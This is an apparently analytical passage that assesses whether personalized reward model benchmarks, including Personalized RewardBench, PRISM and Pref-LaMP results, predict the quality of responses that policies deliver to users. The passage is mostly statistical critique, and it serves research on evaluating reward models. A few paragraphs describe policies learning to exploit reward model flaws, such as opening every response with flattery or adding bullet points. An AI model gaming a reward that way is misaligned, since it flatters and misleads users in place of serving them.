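Ma and colleagues could run a simple version with their existing pairs. People who have faced the same question as the asker, such as other doctoral students who were bored with their research, would read both responses without seeing the aspects and say which they would rather receive. If 95% picked the response labelled as chosen, the two responses would differ mainly in general quality, whereas if about half did, the label would depend on the asker.

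New pairs could avoid the problem. Gemini could write one response to meet the asker's aspects and the other to meet those of a second person with much the same question, instead of writing one that avoids the asker's aspects. For the question about the ailing father, one response might cover sharing care with a sister and making the savings last, while the other covers dementia and the guilt of moving a parent. Each response would be chosen for one user and rejected for the other. A model that ignored the user's history would prefer the same response for both users, so it would score exactly 50%. The same is true in RMGAP of a model that ignores the prompt, which is what changes there instead of the history.

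## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts what users receive

Benchmarks test how a reward model ranks existing responses. Users receive responses that the reward model helped to select, or that were written by a policy trained with it. An error that hardly affects a benchmark score can make these responses much worse.

Suppose that one response in fifty opens with flattery, and that a reward model always scores such responses highest. Only about 4% of random pairs contain exactly one of them, so this flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 4 points. In Best-of-16 selection, however, the user has a 28% chance of receiving such a response, because the reward model picks one whenever any of the 16 drafts opens with flattery. With 64 drafts the chance is 73%. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the policy can learn to open every response with flattery.

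### Evidence from general reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied this problem in an artificial setting where they knew the true reward. They trained ten reward models on the same data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn then played the part of human preference, and the other nine served as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they used the imperfect model to steer an 8B Llama policy and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

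$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi$ is the policy steered by the imperfect model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy steered by the true one. Wen and colleagues compared this share with accuracy on RewardBench pairs, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.75 for Best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore predicted the share fairly well, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

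Part of the loss is unavoidable. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, the highest-scoring response is usually one whose noise happened to be favourable. When both follow bell curves, the share of the apparent improvement that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_z$ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the noise. If the two are equal, pairwise accuracy is 75% and half of the apparent improvement is real. Accuracy alone would then determine the outcome. But as selection became stronger, Wen and colleagues found that the true reward held steady in some combinations and fell in others with similar accuracy. Errors that depend on a feature of the response, like the flattering opening, could produce such a fall, because stronger selection finds more responses with that feature.

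The correlation also depended on the kind of prompt used to measure accuracy. For Best-of-N on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, compared with only 0.29 for accuracy on chat pairs. The ten reward models differed only in how many of their labels were wrong. Reward models in use differ in many other ways, so accuracy may predict their outcomes less well.

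In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, both LLM judges that explain their reasoning before they choose. Their accuracies on three general benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same 8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

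They attribute the difference to the judges' reasons. In one of their examples, a judge correctly prefers a comforting reply to a clinical one, but only because the comforting reply has bullet points, so a policy trained by that judge would learn to write bullet points. When RRM-32B chose correctly, its explanation failed to match a reference explanation 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

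Across all the reward models Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. A stricter score, which also requires a matching explanation, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The correlation for accuracy is low largely because accuracy did not predict the failure of one model, RRM-32B. Among the six other reward models for which they list policy scores, accuracy was a reasonable guide, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.81, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score.

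A personal reward model can also rank answers correctly for the wrong reason. If a user prefers answers that support home care, and those answers tend to be shorter, the model may learn to reward brevity instead. It may still rank many of that user's pairs correctly, but a policy guided by it will write shorter and shorter answers.

### The downstream test of Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark predict how well a reward model steers a policy. They used the six scalar models from their main results. They chose a weak policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, so that any improvement would come from the reward model. For Best-of-N, the policy wrote 16 drafts per question. For PPO, they trained a separate copy of the policy with each reward model and had it answer every question once. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, then used the asker's rubric aspects to score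 the responses from 0 to 1. The original policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (rank) | Best-of-16 score (rank) | PPO score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
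| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For Best-of-16, the differences are 0, 3, 0, 0, 1 and 4. Their squares add up to 26, so the correlation is $1 - 156/210 = 0.257$. For PPO, the squares add up to 22 and the correlation is 0.371.

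Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Six models can be ordered in 720 ways, of which 237 (33%) match the Best-of-16 ranking at least as well as the benchmark does, and 179 (25%) match the PPO ranking at least as well as the benchmark does. With six models, a correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. Ma and colleagues would have needed about 30 models for a correlation of 0.37 to be significant.

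The most striking case is InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark, not far above chance, but second in both downstream rankings. On arts questions its benchmark accuracy was 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing, yet the drafts it picked for those questions scored higher than those picked by any other model. One possible explanation is that it favours long responses. That bias would help little on the benchmark, where both responses in a pair have at most 100 words. But if the policy's drafts varied more in length, the model would have picked longer drafts, which would have covered more of the aspects. Ma and colleagues could test this by measuring the drafts' lengths.

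The correlations depend heavily on one model, InternLM2 1.8B. Without it, they would be 0.7 for Best-of-16 and 0.9 for PPO. There is no good reason to exclude it, but six models are too few to show whether it is a rare exception. The accuracies are also uncertain. Ma and colleagues report different accuracies for the same six models in their paraphrasing check, and these give a Best-of-16 correlation of 0.43 instead of 0.26.

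### The case for the benchmark

Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark reliably predicts how a reward model will guide a policy. They rely mainly on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking, because developers mostly want to find the best reward model. On one of these measures, NDCG, the benchmark scores 0.92 for Best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, while the two parts of PersonalRewardBench score between 0.66 and 0.70.

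These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. With six models, NDCG is at least 0.90 for any order that puts the best model first and at most 0.88 for any other order. The average over all 720 orders is 0.70. A score of 0.92 therefore shows little more than that the benchmark identified the best model, which a random order would do one time in six. The benchmark's lead over PersonalRewardBench in rank-biased overlap is exactly 0.2, which is the credit for agreeing on first place.

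The benchmark also does better than PersonalRewardBench on the remaining measures, including Spearman's correlation, which is between 0.03 and 0.14 for PersonalRewardBench. But all these comparisons use the same six models, and the two downstream rankings are nearly the same, so the additional measures provide little independent evidence.

Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are robust because each accuracy is based on 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject area and has a margin of error of about 3 points. This makes each model's accuracy more certain, but there are still too few models to show whether accuracy predicts what users receive. The margins also don't settle the order of the models, since the four in the middle are within 2.6 points of one another.

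In the PPO experiments, Ma and colleagues switched off the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point, and some of the policies seem to have collapsed. The one trained with Skywork 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.02 on society questions, and two of the six scored lower on average than the original policy. With training this unstable, a second run might well produce a different ranking.

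Even a high correlation would have shown little about personalisation, because the reward models had no information about individual users. The experiment can only test whether models that are good at picking the response askers usually want from a fixed pair are also good at picking such responses from a policy's drafts.

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma and colleagues gave general reward models the user's profile. A 7B policy wrote 64 drafts for each prompt, and the researchers compared the reward models' picks with those of an oracle that always picks the draft with the most word overlap with a reference text. Across nine datasets, the best of four reward models achieved at most 23% of the oracle's improvement over a single draft. It achieved none of that improvement in the three subject areas of LaMP-QA, although the reference texts there were apparently the model-written responses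 from Personalized RewardBench.

The oracle is too high a standard because some of its advantage comes from chance word matches. The best draft by the first measure of overlap was also the best by a second measure only 12% to 37% of the time. Fine-tuning one of the reward models on similar drafts raised its share of the improvement to between 22% and 70%, so reward models can learn much of what the task requires.

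However, little of this may have to do with the individual user. The same study compared several personal reward models, including versions of VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe, on explanations of why a product or place would suit a user. Swapping in what a trained method had learned about a different user changed the overlap score by at most 0.0008, while typical scores were between 0.15 and 0.27. The policy already had the user's profile when it wrote the drafts, which may have left little for a personal reward model to add.

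### Steering a policy word by word

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how well personal reward models steer a policy. They considered training a separate policy for each user too expensive and generating many drafts too slow, so they used *reward-guided decoding*, which steers a single shared policy as it generates text.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, reward-guided decoding takes the policy's most probable next tokens and picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

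$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, $r_u$ is the score from user $u$'s reward model, and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Suppose the policy gives one token a log-probability of −1 and another −1.5, and the user's reward model scores them 0 and 1. The first token has the higher combined score when $\lambda = 0.2$ (−1 against −1.3), but the second does when $\lambda = 1$ (−0.5 against −1).

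To test whether a reward model gives useful guidance, Rezk and colleagues introduce *policy accuracy*. They apply the same formula to every token of the chosen and rejected responses in a test pair, and add up the values for each response:

$$s_u(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\left[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher total. It measures the policy and the reward model together, but only on existing responses. Because log-probabilities are never positive, these totals tend to favour shorter responses. Rezk and colleagues use the average per token for the policy without steering, so comparisons between the steered and unsteered policies may partly reflect response length.

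The personalization methods were tested on three datasets. In TLDR, a dataset of summaries, users differ in a simple style preference. LoRe had 82.6% accuracy as a reward model and a policy accuracy of about 81%. A simple method with a small network for each user had 76.8% accuracy as a reward model, but its policy accuracy was only 50% to 55%, below the 62% to 65% of the policy without steering. PAL was the most accurate reward model, at 87.0%, but it does not support the kind of decoding used to steer the policy.

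Across the methods, the two accuracies had a Kendall correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.31 for the smallest of three policies and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger ones. Calculating the correlation from the published averages for the eight methods gives 0.21 for the smallest policy and −0.14 for both larger ones, so Rezk and colleagues may have used individual training runs rather than averages. Either way, eight methods are too few to distinguish a weak relationship from none.

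On PRISM, a user-blind reward model was more accurate than every personal one. In the main results, which use one test choice from each of 139 users, the user-blind model scored 77.9% and the personal ones scored between 52.8% and 74.3%. Its lead was much smaller across all the test choices, where it scored 64.5%, compared with 62.7% for PReF and 62.5% for PAL.

Reward accuracy again correlated only weakly with policy accuracy, between 0.17 and 0.29. VPL had the highest policy accuracy with the two smaller policies, and the user-blind model had the highest with the two larger ones. But these differences were at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error of about 8 points for 139 choices.

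The personal methods may have been at a disadvantage on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues note that LoRe's published code does not reproduce its original PRISM results. They also found that the original tests of PReF used PRISM prompts with simulated choices, in which GPT-4o-mini judged each of 1,809 pairs on behalf of 50 different users. PReF depends on different users judging the same pairs, and the real PRISM data lack this overlap.

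### Comparing the output with what users wrote

The third dataset, Pref-LaMP, contains text that the users wrote themselves. Rezk and colleagues built it from an existing collection of researchers' abstracts and titles. The chosen response is the title that the researcher gave the paper, and the rejected response is the title of another paper on a similar subject. A steered policy can also write a title of its own, which Rezk and colleagues compare with the real one by word overlap (ROUGE-1, here out of 100). These are the results for the largest policy, with 7B parameters:

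| Method | Reward accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) | Win rate by its own score (%) | Overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-blind reward model | 85.0 | 69.1 | 99.9 | 46.0 |
| User-blind, reward averaged over tokens | 84.7 | 78.4 | 84.4 | 38.9 |
| GenARM, user-blind, trained to score tokens | 83.9 | 72.1 | 99.8 | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0 | 66.5 | 96.3 | 41.1 |
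| PReF | 51.5 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 67.8 | 48.4 | 37.6 |
| No steering | – | – | – | 45.5 |
| Eight random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7 | – | 47.4 |
| Eight relevant examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 48.9 |

None of the three ranking measures predicts the overlap. Their Kendall correlations with it are all between −0.19 and −0.02 across the four policy sizes. The ordinary user-blind model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but its titles were no closer to the real ones. The reward model with the highest policy accuracy produced some of the worst titles.

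Win rates can mislead when the same reward model guides the writing and scores the result. Each model compared titles written under its guidance with titles written without any. GenARM scored the guided title higher in 99.8% of cases, although the guided titles were slightly less similar to the researchers' titles. Guidance steers the policy toward text that the reward model scores highly, including text that it overrates, so a high score from the same model is no evidence that the user would agree. Rezk and colleagues note that earlier tests of reward-guided decoding often used this circular method.

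Putting examples of the user's choices in the policy's prompt worked better with larger policies. With the 7B policy, eight examples on related subjects gave an overlap of 48.9, about 3 points higher than the best reward model. With the two smallest policies, examples did worse than the best reward models. Rezk and colleagues recommend examples over personal reward models for policies of 3B parameters or more.

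It is less clear that the examples conveyed anything personal. A researcher's earlier titles on the same subject are likely to share technical terms with the new one, and the policy can learn the usual length of a title from any real titles. Using examples from another researcher in the same field would have separated these effects from the individual's style, but Rezk and colleagues did not try this.

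The choice of test pairs also limits what the experiment shows about reward accuracy. A reader can often tell which title belongs to an abstract without knowing the author, and the user-blind models picked the right title about 85% of the time. Accuracy on these pairs therefore measures how well a model matches titles to abstracts more than how well it captures the author's taste. Accuracy on pairs of titles matched for general quality might better predict what users receive.

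Steering may also have had very little effect on the titles. The user-blind model, LoRe and a third method had reward accuracies of 85.0%, 65.6% and 67.3%, but their overlap scores were within 0.05 points of one another at every policy size. Their small lead over the policy without steering might come from the decoding procedure itself. Running the procedure with $\lambda = 0$ would test this.

The reward models were also small, with 0.5B parameters on PRISM and Pref-LaMP and fewer on TLDR. Most had been trained to score complete responses, but reward-guided decoding needs a score after every token. GenARM was trained to provide those token-level scores and did no better, so this mismatch can't be the only problem. The results don't show how well a larger reward model would choose between finished drafts.

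Word overlap with a single title is also a crude measure of preference. An author might have been equally happy with a title that shares few words with the published one. Putting examples in the prompt also scored better on BERTScore, which compares meaning rather than exact words, but BERTScore still uses the published title as its only reference. People also don't always want an assistant to write the way they do, especially if they ask for help because they find writing hard.

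### Asking the users

Neither Rezk and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues had the users judge the responses, and in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* Ma and colleagues leave a human study for future work. Such a study would need the same people to supply the choices that a personal reward model learns from and later judge the responses generated with it.

In such a study, each person would first compare about 20 pairs of responses. They would then send new prompts and, for each one, receive two responses from the same policy, one steered by their own reward model and one by another participant's, without knowing which was which. Any general improvement from steering would benefit both responses about equally. If people preferred the response steered by their own reward model more than half the time, the method would have captured something about them as individuals.

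If people preferred their own version 55% of the time, the study would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At 60%, it would need about 190. Several comparisons from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, so the study would actually need somewhat more. Finding out whether benchmark accuracy predicts these preferences would take many more comparisons, because researchers would have to repeat the study with dozens of reward models.
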